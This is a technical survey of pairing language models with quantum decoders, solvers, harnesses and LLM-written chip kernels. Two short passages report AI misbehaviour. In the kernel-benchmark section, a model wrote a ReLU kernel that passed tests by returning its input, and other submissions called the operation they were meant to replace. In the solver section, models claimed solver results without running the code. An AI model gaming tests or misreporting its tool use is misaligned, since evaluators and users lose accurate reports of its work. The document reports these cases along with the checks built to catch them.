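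An LLM could use such a machine to search for a better catalyst. It might propose a thousand candidates, run an ordinary chemistry program on all of them, and pick ten for which the program's approximations are unreliable. The quantum computer would calculate the energies of those ten, and the LLM would use the results to choose the next candidates. The calculations would take hours and the machines would exchange only a few kilobytes, so the interface would add negligible overhead.

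If no conventional computer could calculate those energies accurately enough, the suite would do something that none of its parts could do alone. Of all the hardware that might be combined with an LLM, a quantum computer probably makes the clearest case for the strong reading. However, it would add only one narrow ability, and a human chemist could use it just as well. Ordinary approximations, including neural networks trained on chemical data, also keep improving and may be good enough for most molecules. Quantum computers can't solve every such problem, either. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains that finding a system's lowest energy state is probably hard even for quantum computers, but that cooling it to a nearby stable state is easy for them and, under a widely believed conjecture, hard for conventional ones.

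Useful calculations of this kind are still well out of reach. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical advantage in fields such as chemistry and materials science will require between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. Run one after another at 10 microseconds each, these operations would take between 2.8 hours and about four months. In today's experiments, such as *Molecular energies from sparse quantum prolate diagonalization on a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2026), researchers still have to check carefully how noise affects the machine.

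Errors are the main limit. In October, Quantinuum (2026) announced a record of about five errors per million operations on an error-corrected qubit in its Helios computer, which stores qubits in trapped ions. At that rate, a billion operations would produce about 5,000 errors. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) adds that the figure applies to storing information. A simple operation between two error-corrected qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. Helios has 98 physical qubits and used up to 37 of them for each error-corrected qubit. Known useful applications need around 100 error-corrected qubits.

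Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 error-corrected qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. Each enlargement of the error-correcting code has so far cut errors by a factor of 12, and the projection holds only if six or seven more enlargements do the same. The company expects its first fully fault-tolerant computer by 2029.

### AI hardware that corrects quantum errors

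An error-corrected qubit spreads its information over several physical qubits. In the simplest scheme, three qubits should all have the same value, and the machine repeatedly checks whether the first agrees with the second and the second with the third. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has probably flipped, and if both fail, the second probably has. The checks locate the error without reading the stored value, because reading it would destroy the amplitudes. Working out the most likely error from the checks is called decoding, which is unrelated to the decode phase of an LLM.

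Practical codes produce far more checks. According to *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026), one common code of size d gives d² − 1 bits per round for each error-corrected qubit, or 224 bits for d = 15. If 100 such qubits each ran one round per microsecond, the decoder would receive 22 gigabits per second. It also has to produce its results in time, because later operations often depend on earlier measurements.

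Quantum computers therefore need fast conventional hardware beside them, and Nvidia wants to supply it. Nvidia (2025) published a technical description of NVQLink, its architecture for connecting quantum processors to its own chips. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) gives Quantinuum's account of a calculation on Helios in which a GPU did the decoding over NVQLink. At seven points in the calculation, the next operation depended on a corrected measurement, so there were 128 possible paths. The GPU returned its answer in time at all seven points.

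In a separate test, decoding on the GPU reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. A ten-layer calculation would then succeed about 93% of the time instead of 32%. The improvement comes from the corrections themselves, so another processor that ran the same decoding algorithm quickly enough should achieve it too.

Decoding for trapped ions doesn't have to be very fast. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) reports that in an earlier demonstration on Helios, the GPU typically needed only 67 microseconds of the 2 milliseconds available. An ordinary processor may be enough. In *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU*, Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse (2026) tested a decoder from IonQ, a competitor of Quantinuum, on workloads with up to 408 error-corrected qubits and a million of the most demanding gates. One CPU did all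 the decoding. Assuming 1 to 5 milliseconds per cycle, it slowed the calculation by less than 0.3% at a low error rate and less than 12% at a rate five times higher. IonQ hasn't built a quantum computer of that size, and its codes differ from those in the Helios experiment, but the result suggests that slower quantum machines can do without GPUs for longer than Nvidia's marketing implies.

Superconducting qubits work much faster, which leaves less time for decoding. Nvidia (2026) puts the required response time at around 10 microseconds and proposes using its LPUs, the chips it sells for fast LLM output. Their fixed schedule makes the response time predictable, and their on-chip memory can hold the recent checks. In Nvidia's plan, a GPU learns the pattern of the noise and calibrates the machine, LPUs decode, and a CPU directs the program. According to Nvidia's own comparisons, as given in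 an AI-generated summary on its page, LPUs decode one common code more than ten times faster than a CPU, and another with less than a hundredth of a GPU's delay.

Much of this decoding runs conventional algorithms on AI hardware, as in the earlier GPU demonstration on Helios and the LPU tests. Neural networks can also decode, and Quantinuum says that its error-correction system includes "tailored AI decoders". *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* recommends a GPU partly because it makes switching between conventional and neural decoders in software easy while the codes are still changing.

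The decoding algorithm accounts for only part of the delay. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* describes a neural decoder on an FPGA that takes 124 of the 550 nanoseconds between the end of the measurement and the correcting pulse. Even eliminating the decoding time would shorten that delay by less than a quarter. Published speeds often exclude the other parts of the delay. *CoDecoder* (2026), which presents a method for making decoders up to 100 times faster, excludes the transfer between CPU and GPU from some of its timings, as does an Nvidia benchmark it uses for comparison.

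## The language model as coordinator of other programs

Ordinary programs are much easier to attach to a language model than quantum processors. The model and the program exchange short texts, and the answer often arrives in less than a second. Researchers can also run one model on hundreds of tasks with and without the program and count how many it solves each way. Software therefore provides the most direct evidence on whether a suite adds abilities, although few published comparisons give both setups the same budget.

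### The loop

An LLM produces only text, so it can't run a program by itself. It relies on a harness, the software around a model that manages its context, its tools and its repeated attempts. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the task and a description of the available programs.
2. The model picks a subproblem that a program could solve and writes a request, such as a few lines of Python.
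3. The harness runs the code and adds the result to the model's context.
4. The model reads the result like any other text. It then corrects its code, asks for something else or gives its answer.

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, tested this loop on 329 combinatorial problems, such as building a schedule or a graph that obeys a list of rules. The models could run Python, including general-purpose solvers, for up to eight rounds. Most successful runs took several rounds, because the models had to find and fix mistakes in their own code. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds, accuracy fell by up to 37 percentage points. (Models that knew about the shorter limit might have done better.)

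### A scheduling puzzle with a hidden mistake

*SCHEDBench* (2026) reports that thirteen LLMs largely failed when they had to write schedules directly. The alternative is to have the LLM translate the problem into a set of mathematical rules for a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying those rules.

Suppose a workshop has one repair crew and an eight-hour day. Machine A needs three consecutive hours of repair. Machine B needs two hours and is available only in hours 2 and 3. How early can the crew finish both?

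The LLM defines x(A,t) as 1 if the crew works on machine A in hour t and 0 if it doesn't, and x(B,t) in the same way. It then writes these rules:

- x(A,t) + x(B,t) ≤ 1 for every hour t
- Σ x(A,t) = 3
- Σ x(B,t) = 2, with x(B,t) = 0 outside hours 2 and 3
- make the last working hour as early as possible

The solver assigns hours 1, 4 and 5 to machine A and hours 2 and 3 to machine B. It correctly reports that this schedule is optimal under the rules it received, but the crew leaves machine A for two hours in the middle of its repair. The correct schedule repairs machine B in hours 2 and 3 and machine A in hours 4 to 6, and finishes an hour later.

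The mistake is in the rule Σ x(A,t) = 3, which requires three hours in total instead of three in a row. *OptArgus* (2026) gives this same error as an example of a rule that loses its meaning in translation. A correct version adds a variable y(s), which is 1 if the repair of machine A starts in hour s. Exactly one y(s) must equal 1, and

x(A,t) = y(t) + y(t−1) + y(t−2)

The solver can't detect the mistake because it never receives the English description. Testing another case may not reveal it either. For example, if machine B were available only in hours 4 and 5, the faulty rules would correctly put machine A in hours 1 to 3. A separate program that checks finished schedules against the original description would catch the error, unless the LLM that wrote the checker misread the description in the same way.

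*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such systems return wrong answers. Three LLMs wrote programs for 100 kinds of problem, and the researchers ran the programs on 4,577 cases. Between 14% and 39% of the returned answers were wrong when the LLMs wrote the whole search in Python, compared with 11% to 16% when they used Python only to describe the problem to a solver. Asking for faster programs made the typical program only 3% to 12% faster, and for the weakest model it lowered the share of correctly solved cases from 44% to 37%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that the LLM describe the problem and leave the search to the solver.

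The harness also has to make sure that the solver ran. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that LLMs sometimes presented a conclusion as the solver's output without running the code. Running the code gave a different result. To prevent this, the harness itself can copy the solver's output into the final answer.

### What tools add to the same model

The table shows some of Pati and colleagues' results, as the share of problems solved.

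| Model | Without tools | With Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |

A solver alone would score zero, because it can't read a problem in English. For most of these models, the LLM and the solver together solve many problems that neither solves alone. This is the gain in ability that the strong reading requires, though repeating the comparison with a larger budget for the LLM might change the result.

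Models without tools might close part of the gap if they had more compute. Pati and colleagues did not give the models equal compute with and without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained the most from tools, ran without extended reasoning, and Pati and colleagues conclude that tool calls and reasoning can partly replace each other. Its 52-point gain therefore probably overstates what the solver contributed.

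Giving a model tools can raise or lower the number of tokens it uses. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) gave models a computer algebra system. With it, GPT-5.5 scored highest, solving 75.2% of the problems, but tool access increased token use by a factor of 4.5 to 99 across the models. A fair comparison would let the model without tools use as many tokens, through longer reasoning or more attempts.

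*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) comes closest to an equal-budget test. With tools, GPT-OSS-20B used 4% fewer tokens and gained 4 percentage points in mathematics, while Qwen3-Coder-30B used 43% fewer and gained 10.5 points. Running the code also takes compute, but usually little compared with running the LLM. Both models are small and date from 2025, and no equivalent test of a leading 2026 model seems to exist.

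*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) shows how completely a model can depend on its tool. Two Qwen3 models worked on a long calculation with code execution, using at most about 35% more tokens than without it. The researchers then disabled code execution but left the earlier work in the context. The models got the next step right at most 0.4% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, and further attempts didn't help.

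Tools don't always help. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested agents that work with images as well as text, and found that tools didn't consistently expand the set of tasks the agents solved or save tokens. Tools probably help most when a task depends on long, exact calculation, which LLMs do badly and conventional programs do well.

### Adding an exact checker

An exact checker lets a system benefit from a model that is usually wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

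1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 500, this is over 99%. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 500 answers to trust.

Google DeepMind built several systems on this principle. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggested extra points and lines for a diagram, and a conventional program worked out what followed from them. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program, and learned from the ones that Lean accepted. Together, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the idea to programs. An LLM proposes changes, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best ones are the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

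These systems support the strong reading well, because the checker can't produce good ideas and the model can't reliably tell which of its ideas are right. However, the systems work only where a program can judge the answer, which excludes much of the work that general AI would have to do.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a group of LLM agents search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. The proofs are informal and the system has no exact checker, though Zheng and colleagues suggest adding AlphaProof to make the proofs more reliable. In May 2026 the system scored 48%, then a record, on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, while the Gemini model it uses scored 19%. A contributor to Tier 4 writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the problems had to be ones a professional mathematician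 would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Zheng and colleagues don't appear to have tested the Gemini model with as much computation as the whole group used, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the agents working together.

OpenAI used Lean differently in August 2026, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and only afterward the model translated the arguments into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs contain no unproved steps. Lean thus confirmed the results, but OpenAI doesn't credit it in this account with helping to find them. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems the model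 had tried and failed to solve.

Checking results becomes more important as their number grows. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) acknowledged that research proofs are hard to verify without expert review. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Experts don't need to check every step of a Lean proof, but they still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. If it doesn't, Lean can correctly prove the wrong statement, a mistake like the one in the repair schedule.

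### One model, two harnesses

Changing the harness can make a large difference even if the new harness provides no solver or checker. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games on a coloured grid, whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. A system that takes 100 actions to finish a level with a human baseline of 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

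ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model launched in September 2026, gave two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both come from the same semi-private games, run with different harnesses. The Standard harness gives the model its past observations and visible replies at each turn but discards its private reasoning, and it drops the oldest turns once the history grows too long. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning between turns and replaces old turns with a summary (compaction).

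The headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, with maximum effort for the 62.7% and high effort for the 99.9%. The table compares the harnesses at equal settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Memory is the most likely explanation for the gap between Astra's scores with the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model repeatedly had to work out things it had already discovered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, keeping Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. Extra spending doesn't explain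 Astra's gap, because the higher-scoring Provider Adapter runs cost less. An added ability to calculate or search doesn't explain it either, because neither harness gave Astra a solver or a code interpreter.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the causes by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The average score was 9 when the harness dropped old turns and 63 when it summarised them. The average fell to 36 when Lencevicius removed a sentence that invited the model to keep notes, and rose to 72 with the full Provider Adapter. These figures are rough, because each game counted only once per setting, and two runs of one game at the same setting scored 58 and 18.

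In a simpler experiment, Lencevicius gave another model a fact early in a task and asked for it later, after the harness had dropped that part of the history. The model succeeded in all 200 cases when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't. Lost memory therefore matters most when a model can't recover the information from its surroundings.

The gap between Astra's scores shows that a benchmark result depends on both the model and its harness. Both runs used a harness, so they don't show what the model could do without one. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, and believes that a future general AI should succeed with it. The Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. A comparison between models must use the same harness for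 all of them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

A harness can give a model tools as well as memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra with *PRO-LONG* (2026), a harness that keeps a searchable log of the game and lets the model run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote programs to find a path, handle combat and predict how guards would move. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

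Claims about such harnesses need careful reading. Nvidia says that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is from the semi-private games and the 100% is from the public games, which are easier. Some harnesses also help only on games like those their designers had in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

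### Do newer models make harnesses unnecessary?

One objection to building such suites is that the next model may do by itself what the last one needed a harness to do. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. None of these results used a harness made for the games. Similarly, in mathematics, QbitAI reported in September that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, about twice the score of Google's group of agents on the original in May.

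*ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will end up inside AI companies' products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a method of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. Retained reasoning and compaction have also moved into products. OpenAI says it trains its models with both and uses them in ChatGPT.

But an AI company can build a function into its product without training the model to perform it. A customer who sends the company a question can't see whether the model answered alone or called a search engine and a code interpreter first. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that models on its leaderboard could be using tools in this way. In such cases the suite still exists, but the user can't see it.

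An LLM would also need far more time than a conventional program to do exact search itself. A conventional program can do a million simple search steps in well under a second. An LLM that wrote out each step in 20 tokens would need 20 million tokens, which would take more than two days at 100 tokens per second. A better model might find a shortcut that needs far fewer steps, but for many combinatorial problems nobody knows a general one. Models are therefore likely to incorporate memory management and habits of reasoning sooner than exact search.

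Models also have to learn to use a harness. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), before training, a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a simple loop but only 18 in a more elaborate harness. After training on an expert model's corrections, it solved 47 to 52. The training had partly taught it to operate the harness, so training and tools can reinforce each other.

If models could design their own harnesses, they would need less human help. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build 27 harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise each one twice. On games not used for the revisions, the average score rose by only 2.8 points from about 25, and the uncertainty range included zero. Harnesses that people helped develop had reached 100 on the public games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits from automatic revision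 on the same benchmark, so the result seems to depend on how the revision works.

### Calling a chip instead of a program

An LLM could call an optical or quantum processor through the same loop, but each call might take much longer. Eight calls to a one-second program add eight seconds, while eight calls to a device with an hour-long queue add eight hours. During each of these long waits, the server must either store the conversation's KV cache or recompute it afterwards. The model would have to prepare its requests carefully, because trial and error would be too slow.

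Each call might also be expensive, and LLMs are not yet good at rationing calls. *AllocBench* (2026) gave four models a limited budget and tested whether they would wait for evidence that a need would recur before spending it. Every model waited more than 70% of the time in an abstract version of the problem, but none waited more than 12% of the time when the same problem involved tool calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that most models responded to higher prices but still systematically exceeded their budgets. Both studies used software tools, so they are only indirect evidence about chips. A harness could enforce a spending limit, but the model or another program would still have to choose the most useful calls.

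Checking an unusual chip's answer can be easy or almost impossible, depending on the task. Suppose an optical chip multiplies two matrices A and B, each 4,096 by 4,096, and returns C. Repeating this in the ordinary way would take about 69 billion multiplications. A digital processor can instead pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 50 million. A large difference reveals an error, but small differences have to be allowed because analog hardware is slightly inexact.

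No such shortcut is known for many of the molecular energies that a chemist might want from a quantum processor. Calling the processor is worthwhile only if conventional programs can't calculate the energy accurately, which means they can't confirm the result either. Chemists could test the processor on molecules whose energies they already know, or measure the new molecule in a laboratory. But a measurement could take far longer than the calculation, so the LLM might have to choose its next candidate before anyone knew whether the last answer was right.

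## Programming mixed hardware, and language models that write the code

Before a language model can call an unusual chip, or run on one, someone has to write the software that makes the chip do useful work. Writing it takes time and rare expertise, and a good chip can go unused without it. LLMs have begun to write some of this software. They often succeed on digital chips that already have a working compiler, but spiking, analog and quantum devices pose problems that go beyond writing code.

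### How one missing program can hold up a chip

AI developers usually define their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which offers hundreds of operations, from matrix multiplication to sorting. Each operation needs a kernel, which is a small program that carries it out on one type of chip, and a new chip starts with no kernels.

*KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes how a single missing kernel can slow a model's responses. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, for example by grouping ages into bands. If Meta's own accelerator, MTIA, lacks a kernel for one of these operations, the company may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers. For one production model, adding such servers raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 milliseconds to 97, just under the limit of 100.

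The team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one platform. At that rate, 200 kernels would take one person 8 to 31 years, and a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. Meta can pay for this work, but the maker of a new optical or neuromorphic chip may not be able to.

### From a line of code to a chip

Take a simplified feed-forward step, y = ReLU(Wx), where x is the list of 4,096 numbers that represents a token, W is a matrix of weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. On a digital chip, the step might run as follows:

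1. A developer writes it as one line of PyTorch, which specifies the result but not how to compute it.
2. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, merges the multiplication and the ReLU into one kernel. The chip then doesn't have to write Wx to memory and read it back.
3. The kernel divides the work into blocks. If W has 14,336 rows and each block covers 64, the chip runs 224 copies of the kernel, many of them at once.
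4. The compiler translates the kernel into an intermediate representation, a form between the programmer's language and machine code. The first version mentions only blocks and arithmetic, so it would suit many chips. Later versions assign the blocks to parts of one chip, such as MTIA's 64 processing elements.
5. The compiler turns the last version into machine instructions for an Nvidia, AMD or MTIA chip.

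This path fails on less conventional hardware. On a spiking chip, x may arrive as pulses over several steps, and the units keep some charge in between, so the compiler has to account for how they behave over time. On an analog array, someone has to program W into the resistors beforehand, set the converters' voltage ranges and correct for drift, and these steps aren't in the formula. Quantum gates are reversible, but ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so no gate can apply it directly. The programmer has to add qubits to keep the information ReLU discards, take a measurement, or find another algorithm.

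### MLIR, NIR and CUDA-Q

The intermediate representation in step 4 is often MLIR, a framework in which engineers define their own vocabularies, called dialects, and write translations between them. MLIR can describe almost any device for which someone has written a dialect. But a program can contain both a dialect for matrix blocks and one for qubits even if no one knows how to translate between them.

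Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* that MLIR suits neuromorphic computing poorly because it describes sequences of digital instructions, while model neurons change continuously. Their alternative, NIR, describes a network as a graph of standard parts, each defined by an equation in continuous time and by events such as spikes. NIR connects seven simulators to four chips with 11 translators, while a separate translator for each simulator-chip pair would take 28. NIR cannot describe neurons outside its standard set, and it deliberately leaves out how a chip divides time into steps and how precisely it stores numbers.

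Those omissions can change the result. Suppose a unit with a charge of 0.9 receives an input of 0.2. The unit keeps 80% of its charge at each step and fires when the charge reaches 1. It fires on a chip that adds the input before applying the leak, because the charge reaches 1.1, but not on a chip that applies the leak first, where the charge reaches only 0.92.

Pedersen and colleagues ran the same trained networks on several platforms to see how much this matters. A network that recognises handwritten digits scored between 95.4% and 98.5% on every platform. A recurrent network that reads Braille scored 95.0% on the best simulator, 85.0% on the SpiNNaker2 chip and 48.6% on Loihi 2. The recurrent network probably loses more accuracy because each spike influences later ones, so small differences in timing build up. All the tests used digital hardware, and noisy analog chips would add further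 differences.

Nvidia's CUDA-Q lets a programmer combine quantum operations with ordinary CPU and GPU code in one program. It can express gates, measurements and steps that depend on a measurement's outcome, and its compiler uses an MLIR dialect for the quantum part. It doesn't turn ordinary code into a quantum algorithm, so someone still has to find a calculation worth running on qubits. It also doesn't provide spiking neurons or analog weights as building blocks. A programmer could call quantum, spiking and analog hardware from one program, but would still have to decide which device runs each part of the task.

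### Scheduling devices that fail differently

When several devices can run part of a task, a scheduler has to choose between them. A simple rule is to send each job to the device that would finish it first, counting time spent in the queue and transferring data. Suppose a job takes 10 milliseconds on a GPU and 3 on an analog chip, including transfer, and checking the analog result takes 1 more. The analog chip is faster when it is free, taking 4 milliseconds in total, but slower when 8 milliseconds of other work is waiting, which raises the total to 12.

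Failures complicate the choice. A GPU usually fails in an obvious way, for example by running out of memory. An analog chip that has drifted may return a plausible wrong number, which is why its result needs a check. If one result in ten fails the check, running the job again on the same chip may well give the same error, so the scheduler should send it to the GPU. The average time is then

3 + 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 milliseconds

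but every tenth job takes 14. A system with a deadline of 12 milliseconds should therefore use the GPU from the start, even though it is twice as slow on average. Quantum processors also need regular recalibration, and the scheduler has to decide how many runs will make an answer precise enough.

Xu and colleagues list predictable response times and fault tolerance among the open problems in running LLMs on mixed hardware. The processors they describe are GPUs and other digital accelerators, so adding analog and quantum devices would make these problems harder.

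### A stable interface for models

Conventional processors in the same family all carry out a fixed list of instructions, called an instruction set architecture (ISA), so software keeps working when the hardware changes. Intel and AMD build very different chips for the x86 instruction set, and programs from four decades ago still run on them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Intelligent ISA" for LLMs, consisting of tokens, the context window and the protocols for using tools. The model would only have to follow a structured prompt faithfully, while software above it handled knowledge, long-term memory and planning. Engineers could then replace GPUs with neuromorphic chips, living neurons or quantum processors without rewriting that software.

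Part of this already works, because a harness sends text to a model and usually doesn't depend on the hardware the model runs on. Lin and colleagues mention the Taalas HC1, a chip that has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B permanently wired in and produces 17,000 tokens per second. An agent could use the model on this chip like any other.

The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. Its comparison with x86 is imperfect, because an x86 instruction to add two integers gives the same result on every processor, while two models can answer the same prompt differently. A harness that works well with one model may therefore fail with another, even if both follow the interface. The interface also doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is getting a capable model to run on the neurons or qubits underneath it.

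### Can LLMs write the kernels?

If LLMs can write kernels cheaply, a shortage of experts matters much less. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 250 PyTorch tasks. Its main measure is the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as a baseline. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best reasoning models at first matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

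Scores then rose quickly, but some of the improvement wasn't real. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same shape as the test data. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and the test data contained none, so the answer was correct and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues added tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers to catch such tricks.

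They also made the baseline more realistic. The original test ran PyTorch without the GPU's dedicated matrix units, which a programmer can turn on with one setting. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. The other six models did worse. On tasks that chain several operations, the slow baseline explained nearly all of GPT-5.5's drop, so it had inflated those scores more than cheating had. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of all tasks when only the best of its five attempts was counted.

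Those models could not run their code and correct it. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that lets Gemini 3.1 Pro do both on Google's own chip, the TPU v6e. Agents plan a kernel, write it, compile it, test it and measure which parts are slow, then use the measurements to plan the next version. The agents can't change the tests. Without this feedback, Gemini produced a working kernel for only 10 of 50 tasks, even with 100 attempts at each. A typical run with feedback solved 48.

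The best kernels from five parallel runs solved all 50 tasks and averaged 1.62 times the speed of code from Google's standard compiler. Wang and colleagues counted any slowdown as 1.0, which is reasonable if users can keep the compiler's version. The 34 kernels that were faster than the compiler's code were therefore about twice as fast on average. On eight production kernels that also had human-written versions, the system averaged 2.32 times the reference speed, and the human experts averaged 2.02 times.

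A large speedup in one kernel may shorten the whole job only slightly. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, the system described earlier, had sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

### Moving to less familiar chips

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this skill transfers to other hardware by giving agents the same 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms, two of them anonymous. The table shows the share of operations each agent got right and, for those, the average speed relative to the platform's existing version.

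| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code wrote mostly correct kernels on every platform, but on Platform A they ran at less than a fifth of the speed of existing code. It used 173 million tokens on Platform A, compared with 84 million on Nvidia. Some of the failures came from the platforms' own software. Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed, and Moore Threads' compiler rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. Most of the agents ran only once, and newer models may well do better.

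Zang and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. One check replaces the generated kernel with an empty one and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel wasn't producing it. In the tests without feedback, their checks caught 43 submissions that cheated, for example by calling the existing operation they were supposed to replace.

LLMs are trained on much less code for less common chips. *AscendCraft* (2026) reports this shortage for Ascend processors, which also have strict rules on how programs arrange data in memory. Good error messages can partly make up for the lack of examples. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a Meta system that uses LLMs to write kernels for MTIA chips. Giving the models long descriptions of the hardware worked poorly, so they learn its rules from the compiler, the debugger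 and failed tests.

Over many runs, TritorX wrote correct kernels for 481 of 568 operations, or 84.7%, using language models that anyone can download. Hammond and colleagues did not try to make the kernels fast. TritorX also covered 73% of the operations in one run on a simulator of a future MTIA chip, which let engineers find gaps in their compiler before manufacturing the chip. In tests on four complete models, it covered 80% to 87% of the operations each one needed, but even one missing operation can force work onto other servers.

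Meta's more recent results are better. *KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for 160 operations on each of three platforms, including MTIA, and speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on Meta's workloads. These are the company's own figures, and the baseline was PyTorch code that experts had not necessarily tuned for those workloads. *KForge* (2026) extends the approach to Intel and Apple hardware.

### Agents that design the hardware

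LLMs can also help design hardware. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google planned to use the change in a future TPU. This was a small improvement to an existing digital design, and engineers could check that the circuit still gave the right answers.

ArchAgent, the system by Emani and Manjusha mentioned earlier, chooses the parts for a whole data centre. An LLM proposes a mix of chips and networks, gives each group of chips a role, such as prefill or decode, and divides one megawatt of power among the groups. Other agents criticise the plan. The system then uses fixed formulas, not the LLM, to estimate the plan's speed on a mix of AI and scientific work, so the LLM can't invent a good result. The formulas are also used to identify what limits the speed, and the LLM then revises the plan.

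The table compares ArchAgent with simpler search methods. Each method could test up to 100 designs. A score of 1 matches the speed of a system made only of Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Search method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.51 |
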